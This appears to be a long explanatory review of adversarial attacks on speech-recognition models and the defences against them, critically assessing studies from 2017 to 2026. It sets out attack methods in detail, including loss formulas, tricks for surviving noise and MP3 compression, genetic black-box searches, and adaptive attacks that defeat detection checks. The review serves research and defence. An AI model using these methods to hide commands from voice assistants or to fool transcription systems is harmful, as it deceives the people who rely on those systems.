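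Attacks on speech recognisers limit, but do not refute, Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise from near-linear behaviour. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase, although a longer search did so with less noise. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues tested DeepSpeech and a newer recogniser, using the single-step method and a weak version of the many-step one to degrade transcripts, and a stronger attack to force a particular phrase. Near-linear behaviour close to the recording is enough to cause some errors, but forcing a chosen sentence takes a longer search, during which the gradient changes.

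Carlini and Wagner concluded that linearity "does not hold on the audio domain", though they called the evidence preliminary. Their plot compares only one pair of paths. Part of the difference from images may also come from the task, since Goodfellow and colleagues' most successful single steps only had to produce a wrong digit, while Carlini and Wagner were asking one step to get every letter of a sentence right.

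### Why silence is cheap and long sentences cost more

The easiest output to force was an empty transcript. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech output nothing for any phrase with noise below −45 dB, or about 0.6% of the recording's peak. That is a fifth of the average noise needed to force a chosen sentence.

They could have aimed for the empty text, but they got slightly better results by accepting any mixture of blanks and spaces. For each frame, the loss compares the best-scoring silent symbol with the best-scoring other symbol. With *S* for the set containing the blank and the space,

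$$\ell(x) = \sum_i \max\left(\max_{t' \notin S} f(x)^i_{t'} - \max_{t \in S} f(x)^i_t,\; 0\right)$$

The printed formula mistakenly reverses the two scores, as does the paper's loss for sentences. The attack can use whichever silent symbol needs less noise in each frame. Many frames probably need no change, because DeepSpeech divides ordinary speech into far more frames than there are letters.

Carlini and Wagner used the silence result to explain, in part, why a given target was easier to reach from a longer recording. A longer recording contains more sounds, and the attacker can silence the ones that don't fit. Suppose the speaker says "without the dataset the article is useless" and the attacker wants "the data is useless". Deleting "without" and "set the article" leaves the target phrase. If the speaker had said only "useless", the noise would have to create the other 12 characters with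 no similar sounds in the recording to build on.

Each extra character in the target requires noise about 0.1 dB louder, probably for two reasons. Relative loudness reflects only the largest sample of the noise, so it depends on the hardest letter in the sentence, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain a hard one. A longer target also leaves fewer spare frames for blanks and repeats, so the search has less freedom to put letters where the sound already suits them. In a five-second clip of 250 frames, a 30-character target leaves 220 spare frames and a 200-character target leaves 50.

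### Why Houdini missed distant targets

Houdini's failure on targets that sounded unlike the original could have been due to the recogniser or the method. Carlini and Wagner's success with random targets points to the method. For every pair they tried, there was a recording close to the original that DeepSpeech would transcribe as the target, so the difficulty had been in finding such recordings.

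The two groups attacked different recognisers, which leaves a gap in this argument. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) partly addresses it. Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven recognisers, using as each clip's target whichever of three fixed sentences was closest in length to the real one. The recogniser most similar to the network that Cisse and colleagues attacked, a recurrent network with CTC decoding, output the target for 91% of clips, with noise at about 7% of the amplitude of the speech. That is louder than the noise needed for DeepSpeech, but the targets were unrelated to what the speaker said.

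In deriving Houdini, Cisse and colleagues also assumed that the desired text would score close to the text the recogniser already scored highest. This is reasonable when the target sounds like the original, but not when it is an unrelated sentence. Carlini and Wagner's search made no such assumption, and its many small steps could follow the loss where it curves too much for a more direct method.

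### Taking sound away

All of these attacks add something to a recording. Hadi Abdullah, who had led the 2019 study of hidden commands that worked on 12 systems, tried removing something instead. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, his paper with Rahman and colleagues, is named after an error in which a recogniser transcribed "No Evil" as the name of a town in Florida. The team suspected that recognisers depend on parts of the speech signal that people do not need.

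One attack program splits a recording into components, discards the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The components are frequencies found with a Fourier transform in one version, and patterns extracted from the recording by a method called singular spectrum analysis in the other. The program searches for the smallest removal that makes the recogniser get the words wrong. It needs no access to the recogniser's internal workings and makes at most 15 attempts per word. The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker does not choose which wrong words the recogniser produces.

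The group tested a service that identifies speakers and six recognisers: two from Google, Facebook's Wit, open versions of Deep Speech and Deep Speech 2, and the older CMU Sphinx. By altering recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, they could make each of five recognisers get at least 85% of the words wrong. They limited the distortion to the average produced by the sound coding in 2G mobile phones, reasoning that people understand such calls. Sphinx, which is not built on a large neural network, was more resistant than Deep Speech.

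They also altered single speech sounds, lasting 31 milliseconds on average, within 240 recorded sentences. Altering one sound often caused errors in the words after it as well. Wit transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope" after a change to one sound in "greasy". The group roughly estimated that one such change caused errors in seven of the next ten words for Wit and two for Google's standard recogniser. Vowels were the most vulnerable sounds.

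Clips made for Google's telephone recogniser, the hardest system to fool, had an estimated 42% to 87% chance of fooling the other four, compared with 3% to 31% for clips made for Deep Speech. The group estimated these chances by counting how many clips had at least as much distortion as the other system needed on average, not by playing the clips to it. The figures are therefore more a measure of how hard each system is to fool than evidence of transfer.

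Cruder changes to the audio worked less well in two controls. White noise made Google's service get 35 of 100 words wrong, but the clips averaged 1.06 on a standard scale of telephone sound quality from 1 (bad) to 5. Deleting short slices of sound caused errors in at most 71% of words, with a quality score of 1.7.

### The listening test

The group then checked whether people could still understand the altered speech. They phoned workers from Mechanical Turk, played a conversation of about a minute with some parts altered, and asked for a transcript. Of the 61 people left after exclusions, 60 transcribed the male speaker's unaltered passages correctly, and 60 did so for the female speaker. For the altered passages, 56 transcribed the male speaker correctly and all 61 transcribed the female speaker correctly.

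A statistical test comparing average accuracies of 98% on normal passages and 90% on altered ones gave a *p*-value of 0.024. The researchers had set their threshold at 0.01 in advance, so they reported no significant difference. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the difference would have counted as a significant loss of understanding.

The reported statistics match a result in which five people got the normal passage right and the altered one wrong, and nobody did the reverse. An exact test on this split gives a *p*-value of 0.06. That is weak evidence of harm, but it is not evidence that the alteration is harmless. A method that made one listener in twelve miss a few words would produce about this result. The test does establish that most listeners understood the altered speech.

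The group also calls the changes imperceptible, but the test did not establish that. Listeners wrote down what they heard, and nobody asked them whether anything sounded odd. A phone line also degrades speech, which makes missing faint components harder to notice.

### Cues that people do not use

Abdullah and colleagues argue that people ignore the faint components of speech while recognisers have unintentionally learned to depend on them. The 2019 preprint of *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* offers some evidence of where in the network this problem begins. The group gave Deep Speech 2 pairs of original and altered words and measured how much the activity in each of its 13 layers changed, relative to its original size. The change was largest in the initial convolutional layers, which do the job of the MFCC step, and shrank in the recurrent layers but did not disappear.

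The music classifiers of 2015 are consistent with this, since the changes that fooled them were mostly in high frequencies that matter little to a listener. So is *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021), which describes a recogniser that filters out high frequencies both in training and in use. This recogniser was about as accurate as the ordinary version on normal speech and much harder to steer towards an attacker's text, so the ordinary version had evidently been using detail that it could mostly do without. A version that also kept only the most slowly changing features resisted attacks even better but made more mistakes on normal speech.

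A recogniser that fails when a component of speech is removed may not have been using that component as a clue. It may just be reacting to a kind of sound that its training never included. In a defence experiment, Abdullah and colleagues trained small models to recognise ten keywords from speech with the faint components removed. Accuracy on normal speech fell from 85% to 78.6% with the mildest removal and to 37.8% with the harshest. The faint components may carry useful information, or the models may have done worse because they were trained on one kind of sound and tested on another.

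Olivier and Raj later tested the Fourier version on seven recognisers and found that it barely raised the word error rate as long as the removed sound stayed more than 20 dB below the speech. With larger removals, people could easily hear the damage. They noted that Abdullah and colleagues' published examples started from poorer recordings than the clean audiobooks in this test, and suggested that the method may work best on speech that recognisers already transcribe poorly. The two teams also measured distortion differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

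The claim that recognisers rely on cues people ignore is therefore plausible for the systems of 2019, and strongest for imperfect recordings. It explains less about Carlini and Wagner's noise, because their search could use any feature that changed the loss, including features people rely on too, and nobody had shown that the features it used were the faint components.

### Few recognisers, and no rate of ordinary errors

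Carlini and Wagner reported a perfect success rate against a single recogniser, DeepSpeech, and Cisse and colleagues tested little more than one of their own. Four years later, Olivier and Raj complained that most papers on speech attacks still used the same few models, and their own comparison showed that results on one recogniser may not hold for others. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every clip for five of the seven recognisers they compared, usually with noise between 1% and 3% of the speech's amplitude. On a recurrent network with a different kind of decoder, it succeeded on 66% of clips, with noise at about 20%. The ranking of the recognisers also changed with the attack. Transformers, a newer design, resisted untargeted attacks better than recurrent networks did but were more vulnerable to targeted ones.

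The early recognisers were also inaccurate by later standards. The network that Cisse and colleagues attacked got 12% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test set even without an attack, while the best of Olivier and Raj's seven recognisers got 2.85% wrong on the same set. The early experiments could not show whether the weakness was general to speech recognition or would disappear with better training.

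Carlini and Wagner's 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts do not show how often even DeepSpeech fails in ordinary noise, because they searched for each noise with full knowledge of the model. The calculation with 80,000 dimensions shows how unlikely ordinary noise is to point the same way. Measuring how often a recogniser fails in a car or a kitchen requires recordings of people speaking there. An ordinary error rate can also be a poor guide to performance under attack. The recogniser that got 2.4% of words wrong on clean audiobooks got 63.2% wrong when Olivier and Raj added crafted noise at 1% of the speech's amplitude.

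## Early 2018: why the results were thought interesting but limited

In January 2018, most of what researchers knew about adversarial examples came from images, so they could not tell which findings applied to neural networks in general and which applied only to image networks. Carlini and Wagner said in their workshop talk that they attacked speech recognition to find out, and they concluded that most results on images hold for audio with little modification. The main difference they stress in their paper is that a single large step fails to produce a chosen sentence.

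Speech also allowed a comparison with older recognisers built with traditional machine learning. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that nobody had yet made an audio adversarial example for one. Attacks on these systems had produced only noisy commands, like those made for Sphinx. This could mean either that the older systems resist small noise or that nobody had searched hard enough.

Journalists cared more about phones and smart speakers. Carlini and Wagner list Apple's Siri, Google Now and the Amazon Echo as common uses of speech recognition, and an attacker who controls the whole transcript could in principle give such a device any order. But the two researchers attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source program, and none of these products, so their success did not show how a commercial recogniser would respond. An article in The Gradient suggested a more benign use, a device that would buzz quietly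 while people talk and make a surveillance system transcribe their conversation as silence.

### An exact file for a known model

Every success in the paper came from feeding a file directly to DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner reported that their examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, and concluded that the examples "present a limited real-world threat".

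The electronics site Hackaday (2018) described an attempt to play the published files to a Google Pixel phone. The phone picked up the sentence a person would hear and missed the hidden one. The room was noisy, the sound reached the phone poorly, and the files were made for DeepSpeech, not Google's recogniser. The attempt is therefore weak evidence about loudspeakers in particular, because the files might have failed on Google's recogniser even with direct input.

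Part of the fragility has a simpler cause than echoes or poor loudspeakers. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Dörr, Markert and colleagues, 2020) made four altered files with Carlini and Wagner's method, added at most 800 samples (0.05 seconds) of silence to the start of each, and fed them directly to DeepSpeech. Without the silence, DeepSpeech output the target sentence exactly, but with it the output was up to 30 single-character edits away.

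DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so a delay of 320 or 640 samples leaves the division into frames unchanged, while a delay that is not a multiple of 320 moves the boundaries. The search had fitted the noise to one division of the recording. Shifting a recording by half a frame step also changed the MFCCs of the altered version more than those of the original.

A microphone in a room starts recording at an arbitrary moment, so the boundaries would line up exactly only about once in 320 tries. Dörr and colleagues add that moving the loudspeaker by 2.1 cm delays the sound by one sample, so careful timing would not work.

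The attacker also needed DeepSpeech's parameters, because the search follows gradients back through the network. The Register reported that the attack would therefore not yet work on just any recogniser. Carlini and Wagner expected that others would find a way to attack models without access to their parameters.

The method was also slow, taking about an hour to make one example on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, an ordinary graphics card. The card could work on ten examples at once, which cut the time to a few minutes each, but each then needed separate fine-tuning. The 1,000 examples in the main test would take about six weeks one by one, or about four days in batches of ten.

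Spending an hour on a five-second clip is practical for someone preparing a song or an advertisement in advance, but it is 720 times slower than real time, which rules out altering live speech. The Gradient noted that the attacker has to make new noise for every stretch of audio, so the quietly buzzing device it described was not feasible either.

### Ten decibels for noise, fifteen for MP3

The altered files failed under much milder disturbances than playback through a loudspeaker. Adding a little random noise to every sample removed the hidden sentence, even when the noise was too faint to change how DeepSpeech transcribed ordinary recordings. The search stops when the target sentence scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so almost any small change to the audio can make another sentence score higher.

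Carlini and Wagner showed that the search can prepare for such a push. They used a method from image research called expectation over transformation, which minimises the average loss over many random disturbances instead of the loss for one exact file:

$$\text{minimise } |\delta|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\ell(x+\delta+\sigma,\, t)\right]$$

Here *σ* is random noise, and 𝔼 is the average over its possible values. A program can estimate this average by repeatedly drawing fresh noise. Changes that help with most noise samples then add up, while those that help with only one tend to cancel. Carlini and Wagner also made the example "high confidence", meaning that the target has to score well above the alternatives. The perturbation had to be roughly 10 dB louder to keep working under random noise at −30 dB, which is about as loud as the usual perturbation.

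MP3 compression is harder to prepare for, because it rounds numbers to save space and rounding has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner used a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. The program really compresses the recording before it computes the loss, but when it works out the gradient it pretends that compression changed nothing:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \ell(\text{MP3}(x'),\, t) \approx \nabla_{u}\, \ell(u,\, t) \quad \text{at } u = \text{MP3}(x')$$

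Each step computed this way is probably slightly wrong, but the errors average out over many steps. The resulting examples survived MP3 compression with a perturbation about 15 dB louder.

| Version | Relative loudness | Noise peak as share of recording's peak | Noise peak if the recording peaks at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file only | −31 dB | 2.8% | 560 |
| Survives random noise at −30 dB | about −21 dB | 9% | 1,780 |
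| Survives MP3 compression | about −16 dB | 16% | 3,170 |

The last two rows add the reported increases to the average of the main test, because Carlini and Wagner give only approximate increases and do not say how many recordings they tried. At −21 dB the adversarial noise is three times as large as before, and at −16 dB more than five times. Their web page has examples with noise 50, 35 and 20 dB below the recording, and the loudest set gives a fair idea of how loud the adversarial noise must be to survive random noise. Carlini and Wagner also dealt with each disturbance separately, while a real room would add noise, echoes and a shift in the frames all at once.

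### Who would need a quiet attack

Carlini and Wagner called untargeted attacks on speech "usually not interesting" because a misspelt word does little for an attacker. Their own attack could make a system transcribe an exact, chosen sentence, but The Gradient questioned whether even that would let an attacker do much. It argued that speech is rarely the only safeguard in a critical system, and that a voice-controlled device can take ten extra seconds to check that it has understood a command.

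In July 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objected to the many papers that defended models against tiny changes in the name of security without naming an attacker who would have to keep the changes tiny. Goodfellow, one of its five authors, had co-written the 2014 explanation of adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the restrictions they face. Under the strictest rule, the attacker must start from a given recording and alter it so slightly that nobody can tell the difference. A looser rule lets the attacker start from any sound, as long as the result does not arouse suspicion. Another allows audible changes to a given recording if its content survives, as when someone streams a boxing match illegally and crops the picture to evade a copyright filter. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real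 product or service where the strictest rule applied but found no compelling example.

Gilmer and colleagues applied the looser rule about suspicion to voice assistants. An attacker might use a voicemail or television advertisement to hide a command to unlock a door or buy something. How the recording sounds matters only if someone is in the room to hear it and the assistant obeys without speaking a reply. They argued that an attacker who does not mind the assistant announcing what it has done would hardly mind an odd noise beforehand. They asked how much less suspicious a nearly unchanged recording is than a short burst of unintelligible noise, and thought the answer would depend on where the device was.

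This is a strong argument that attackers don't need inaudible noise, but a weaker one that it wouldn't help them. Gilmer and colleagues grant that an attacker may gain deniability or go longer without detection. The argument about spoken replies also applies only to devices that act on what they hear. Software that transcribes a recorded meeting doesn't reply, so if people read only the text, a false sentence could stand until somebody plays the recording. Even then, the noise only has to seem innocent to that person. The Gradient's buzzing device needs even less concealment, because the people talking would know about it and would only need to understand each other.

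The companies that made voice assistants also responded by describing safeguards that apply after transcription. On 10 May 2018 The New York Times reported on hidden commands, in a story reprinted by the Australian broadcaster SBS as *Alexa and Siri can hear this hidden command. You can't*. Amazon told the newspaper that it did not disclose specific security measures but had taken steps to keep the Echo secure. Google said its Assistant had features to mitigate undetectable audio commands. Both companies' assistants could refuse certain commands unless they recognised the user's voice. Apple said its HomePod speaker would not unlock doors, and that an iPhone had to be unlocked before Siri would open apps or websites or touch sensitive data. Google came closest to making a claim about recognition itself, but gave no details.

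News coverage made the Berkeley attack seem closer to working on these products than it was. The Times story suggested that an Echo might hear a shopping order in an altered recording, and MacRumors (2018) described the effect of playing one near an Echo or an iPhone. But the recordings worked only on DeepSpeech, and only when given to it as files rather than played aloud. Earlier attacks had worked on phones through the air, but they used audible noise (2015 and 2016) or ultrasound (2017). In the Fortune article *Undetectable Commands for Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa Raise Serious Security Risks*, Morris (2018) wrote of "massive security implications" but did say that the successes came from laboratories.

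### The precedent of images

Carlini and Wagner answered doubts about whether their attack would work through a loudspeaker or without the network's parameters by pointing to the history of image attacks. The first image attacks had also assumed that the altered file went straight into the network and that the attacker knew its parameters, but later work showed that neither was necessary. The Register noted that in 2017 MIT students had made Google's image software mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a gun. Earlier attacks using hidden voice commands and ultrasound were precedents in audio.

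In 2018, The Gradient wrote that the results might be a cause for concern if speech attacks developed as quickly as image attacks had. Vice's *Attack Targets Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* called it "a safe bet" that attacks played through the air would come. It also mentioned a paper from the previous week in which another team had altered music so that the attack still worked when played through a loudspeaker.

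The analogy was a good reason to expect progress, but it gave no way to predict how loud the noise would have to become. The extra 10 and 15 dB were the only hints. Researchers later made altered recordings that worked through loudspeakers and attacked recognisers without seeing their parameters, although Dörr and colleagues still judged in 2020 that no method worked reliably over the air. These results do not address the question Gilmer and colleagues raised about what an attacker wants.

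### Disturbing the recording on purpose

If a slight disturbance destroys the hidden sentence, a defender can disturb every recording before transcribing it. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues tried this in *ADAGIO* (May 2018), using MP3 compression and AMR, a compression format designed for speech. Both discard sounds that people are unlikely to notice, and the researchers expected the perturbation to be among those sounds. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 500 altered clips from 100 Common Voice recordings. Without compression, 92.45% of the clips produced the attacker's sentence. With either kind of compression, none did.

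But compression did not restore the original words. DeepSpeech's word error rate was 36.9% on the unaltered recordings. On the altered ones it was 128.7% without compression, 78.0% after MP3 and 66.6% after AMR. Compression had in effect turned a targeted attack into an untargeted one. It also raised the error rate on unaltered recordings to 40.0% with MP3 and 48.8% with AMR.

Das and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the compression, arguing that attacks designed to account for it are far too slow and often fail to converge. Four months earlier, Carlini and Wagner had reported adversarial examples that still worked after MP3 compression.

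Other researchers used the same fragility to detect altered clips instead of repairing them. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) added Speex and Opus, two formats used for internet calls, and combined several kinds of processing by vote. According to *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018), the best combination caught 91.2% of the altered clips, and 93.5% of the clips it flagged were altered. Those clips were aimed at a classifier of short spoken commands, a simpler target than a recogniser that transcribes sentences.

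In September 2018, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested whether processing a recording still disrupts attacks when the attacker knows about the processing. They halved the sampling rate and then restored it, rounded every sample to a multiple of 256, or replaced each sample with the median of its neighbours. All three disrupted ordinary attacks. The researchers then included the processing in the attacker's search. To beat the rounding, for example, they built the noise from multiples of 256, which rounding leaves unchanged. They used 50 recordings from each of two collections.

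| Processing | Success, LibriSpeech | Loudness, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Loudness, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved sampling rate | 92% | −21.4 dB | 90% | −20.9 dB |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 98% | −11.0 dB | 100% | −9.5 dB |
| Median of neighbours | 98% | −23.6 dB | 96% | −23.4 dB |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the simple defences fail, and they described the added noise as tolerable to human ears. The loudness figures do not support that description for attacks on rounding. An ordinary attack on the same recordings needed noise at about −36 dB. Rounding forced the attacker to use noise 18 to 20 times as large, peaking at more than a quarter of the recording's level, which anyone would hear. Rounding also raised the error rate on unaltered recordings, by a relative 13% on LibriSpeech and 56% on Common Voice.

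### Checking half a sentence against the whole

Yang and colleagues put more hope in a check they called temporal dependency. The recogniser transcribes the whole clip and then the first half alone, and a program compares the second transcript with the matching part of the first. The two nearly agree for normal speech. DeepSpeech transcribed one normal clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". An altered clip transcribed as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" gave "he goes cancer" for its first half. DeepSpeech's output at each moment depends on sound before and after it, so noise tuned on the whole clip may not work on part of it.

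Yang and colleagues scored the check by the chance that it rates a random altered clip as more inconsistent than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The check scored 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. When they tried to defeat it, altering only the first part of the clip worked 2% of the time, and joining two separately altered parts failed. Searching for noise that produced the attacker's intended text for both half the clip and the whole clip cut the score to 0.61. But when the defender checked a random portion, between 20% and 80% of the clip, the score stayed between 0.79 and 0.89. They concluded that the check resisted attackers who knew about it.

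The check did not last. Researchers re-examined it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), along with a series of defences for images, and noticed a warning sign in the original tests. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on the loudness of the noise, yet their attacks often failed. An attacker with no limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning the recording, so the failures pointed to a fault in the attacks. The re-examiners minimised almost the same quantity as Yang and colleagues had:

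$$L(x') = \ell\left(f(x'),\, t\right) + \ell\left(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, t_{\text{pre}}\right)$$

Here *x*′ₚᵣₑ is the first part of the altered clip, and *t*ₚᵣₑ is the beginning of the target sentence, cut to the length of the recogniser's current output for that part. They stress that *t*ₚᵣₑ must come from the final target, because steering the first part towards the current transcript of the whole clip, which is still changing, would make the two halves of the formula conflict. To beat the random version of the check, they made the noise work for the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the clip at once, and found that it also worked for the portions in between.

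Every clip produced the target sentence and passed the check. The median peak of the noise rose from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, an increase of only 1 dB. The defence had seemed to stop informed attackers, but getting past it took a much smaller increase in noise than getting past MP3 compression did. The re-examiners could not say exactly what had gone wrong in the original tests, because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

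Some later papers still supported compression as a defence. *WaveGuard* (2021) agrees that the temporal check fails but reports that most kinds of processing recover the original transcript, with few wrong characters, from some types of attack. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested compression on small versions of two much newer recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. When the attacker added very faint noise without accounting for compression, Whisper got 38.5% of words wrong unprotected, 19.6% after MP3, and 9% to 11% after neural codecs, which are networks trained to compress sound.

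Prescott and colleagues then let the attacker use five times as much noise and the straight-through shortcut that Carlini and Wagner had used on MP3. Whisper's error rate was 59% when the audio passed through MP3 compression and about 7% when it passed through the neural codecs. The neural codecs looked more robust than they were because the shortcut gave the attacker's search poor directions. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with a smooth approximation of the codec's rounding, the error rates with the neural codecs rose substantially.

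## December 2017 to 2022: attacks without access to the recogniser

Carlini and Wagner's search computes gradients through the recogniser, so it needs the recogniser's parameters, which companies keep private. Attackers without the parameters can send the recogniser thousands of slightly different recordings and keep the changes that move its output closer to what they want. They can also make a recording that fools a recogniser they control and hope that it fools the target too. By December 2017, researchers had shown that repeated queries could fool a model that recognises single words. Fooling models that transcribe whole sentences, and making recordings that transfer from one recogniser to another, proved much harder.

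### Breeding noise for one word

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, first presented at a workshop in December 2017, attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into words such as "yes", "no", "left" and "right". The network gets about 90% of ordinary clips right. The attacker sees the probability it gives each word on its list for a clip, but nothing else about the network.

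The three researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding:

1. The program makes a set of copies of the clip and adds random noise to some of the samples in each copy.
2. It runs every copy through the network and notes the score of the word the attacker wants.
3. It picks pairs of copies as parents, favouring those with high scores.
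4. It mixes the samples of each pair into a new copy (crossover) and, with a very small probability, adds fresh noise (mutation).
5. The new copies replace the old ones, and the program repeats the process until the network outputs the target word or 500 rounds have passed.

If copy *i* has score *s*ᵢ, the probability of choosing it as a parent is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours high scores. With *T* at 0.1, a copy that scores 0.3 is about 7.4 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.1. Weak copies still get an occasional turn, which keeps the whole set from becoming nearly identical too early. Crossover can bring together useful noise that arose in different copies, and the program never needs to know why any of it helped.

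To keep the noise quiet, Alzantot and colleagues confined it to the low 8 bits of each 16-bit sample. Those bits hold values from 0 to 255, so changing them moves a sample by at most 255. Compared with the largest value a 16-bit sample can take, that is

$$\frac{255}{32768} \approx 0.8\%, \qquad 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{32768} \approx -42 \text{ dB}$$

The ceiling is set relative to the loudest sound the file format can store, but a real clip may be far quieter. In a clip that peaks at 2,000, a change of 255 is 13% of the peak, or about −18 dB, and most listeners would hear noise at that level. A clip of a single word also has silence around the word, where people heard most of the noise in Vadillo and Santana's later test.

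The researchers took 500 clips, 50 for each of ten words, and tried to turn each clip into each of the nine other words. The attack succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 cases, and the median clip took 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a good graphics card. When the goal was to produce any wrong word, the attack succeeded every time.

Alzantot and colleagues then asked 23 people to label clips that the network had classified as the attacker's word, and collected 1,500 labels. Listeners gave the original word in 89% of the labels, the attacker's word in 0.6% (about nine labels) and some other word in 9.4%. The test is less informative about whether the noise made the clips harder to understand, because the researchers report no labels for the unaltered recordings. Volunteers made those recordings, and listeners may have misheard some of them even without added noise.

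Alzantot and colleagues also gave a mistaken reason for avoiding gradients. They wrote that the spectrogram and MFCC steps are not differentiable and that there is no efficient way to compute a gradient through them, but Carlini and Wagner computed that gradient in January 2018. The genetic search is still useful because, as Alzantot's team also noted, the attacker doesn't need the recogniser's parameters.

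### From one word to a phrase

A recogniser that writes letters is harder to attack because it can output millions of different texts, and the one the attacker wants may start with almost no probability. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) attacked a recogniser of this kind, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*.

They kept the genetic algorithm but replaced the target word's score with the CTC loss of the target phrase, which can improve even while the transcript stays the same. To compute this loss, they read the network's raw outputs for every frame. The attack therefore did not use the network's parameters, but it did use far more information than the finished text that a commercial service usually returns.

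Two changes to the mutations helped. The researchers filtered the random noise to keep only frequencies above 7 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive. They also let the mutation probability *p* vary from round to round:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{|\text{current score} - \text{previous score}|}$$

Here *α* and *β* are constants. When the score hardly changes, the fraction grows and the program mutates the copies more, which can get it past a point where no single small change helps. When the score changes quickly, the program mutates the copies only a little.

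Random changes work well at the start, when many different changes bring the output closer to the target. Near the end, only a few changes in particular places still help, and random noise seldom hits them. Once the output was within two character edits of the target, the program therefore switched to estimating the gradient. It changed one sample *x*ᵢ by a small amount *δ* and measured the effect on the loss *g*:

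$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x + \delta_i) - g(x)}{\delta}$$

where *δ*ᵢ is a list of zeros with *δ* in position *i*. Each sample needs its own query, so a full gradient for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries. The program instead tested 100 randomly chosen samples in each round, one in every 800.

Taori and colleagues ran the attack on 100 Common Voice recordings. Each target was two random words from the 1,000 most common in English, much shorter than the sentences Carlini and Wagner had used. Within 3,000 rounds, DeepSpeech output the exact target for 35% of the recordings. On average, the output was 2.3 edits away from the target.

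The paper's headline figure is an 89.25% "similarity" between output and target, and it is much more generous than exact success. The researchers computed it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits between output and target}}{\text{length of the original transcript}}$$

It would be more natural to divide the number of edits by the length of the target than by the length of the speaker's sentence. Suppose the speaker's sentence has 40 characters, the target is "paper moon", which has 10, and DeepSpeech writes "papr mon". Two edits out of 40 characters give a similarity of 95%, while two out of 10 would give 80%. With 40 as the divisor, an attack that made DeepSpeech output nothing would still score 75%. With an average of 2.3 edits, a ten-character target would be about 77% right.

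Taori and colleagues argue that a transcription close to the target can count as a success, because people and voice systems tolerate typing errors. This is reasonable for text that a person will read, but less so for a two-word command, where one wrong letter may change the word.

The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of *r* means that the noise has about √(1/*r*² − 1) times the amplitude of the speech. Here that is 0.34, a signal-to-noise ratio of only 9 dB, so the noise is hard to call small. The 99.9% correlation that Taori and colleagues list for Carlini and Wagner would mean about 0.045. Noise above 7 kHz is less noticeable than its level suggests, but the researchers report no listening test.

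### The cost of asking

Other groups kept the evolutionary approach but changed its goals. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) searches for audio that is transcribed wrongly but sounds close to the original. Its attacks raised the word error rates of DeepSpeech and Kaldi, another open recogniser, by as much as 980%, with acoustic similarities of 0.97 to 0.98. The 980% is probably a relative increase, which would take an error rate of 8% to 86%. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) lists other searches of this kind, including a 2020 attack on DeepSpeech that used a particle swarm, in which many candidates move towards the best ones found so far.

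All of these programs need many queries. A survey of the field, *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), found that attacks of this kind took hundreds of thousands of queries for one altered clip. Commercial services charge for each query, and the company may notice so many nearly identical recordings. At the time of the survey, nobody had shown that such an attack could produce a chosen sentence when the attacker saw only the final transcript, or that its clips still worked when played through a loudspeaker. Attacks that exploit the feature step needed about 10 to 15 queries, but they produced either audible noise or errors the attacker did not choose, as in the Kenansville study.

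*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) described an attack that needs only the recogniser's final text, which gives a search very little guidance. Five months later, in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, Biolková and Nguyen (2022) still judged that methods limited to the final text often needed too many queries. They trained a network to predict which directions of change were promising, and achieved results competitive with those of earlier attacks while using significantly fewer queries to the recogniser.

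### 17,243 files and no transfer

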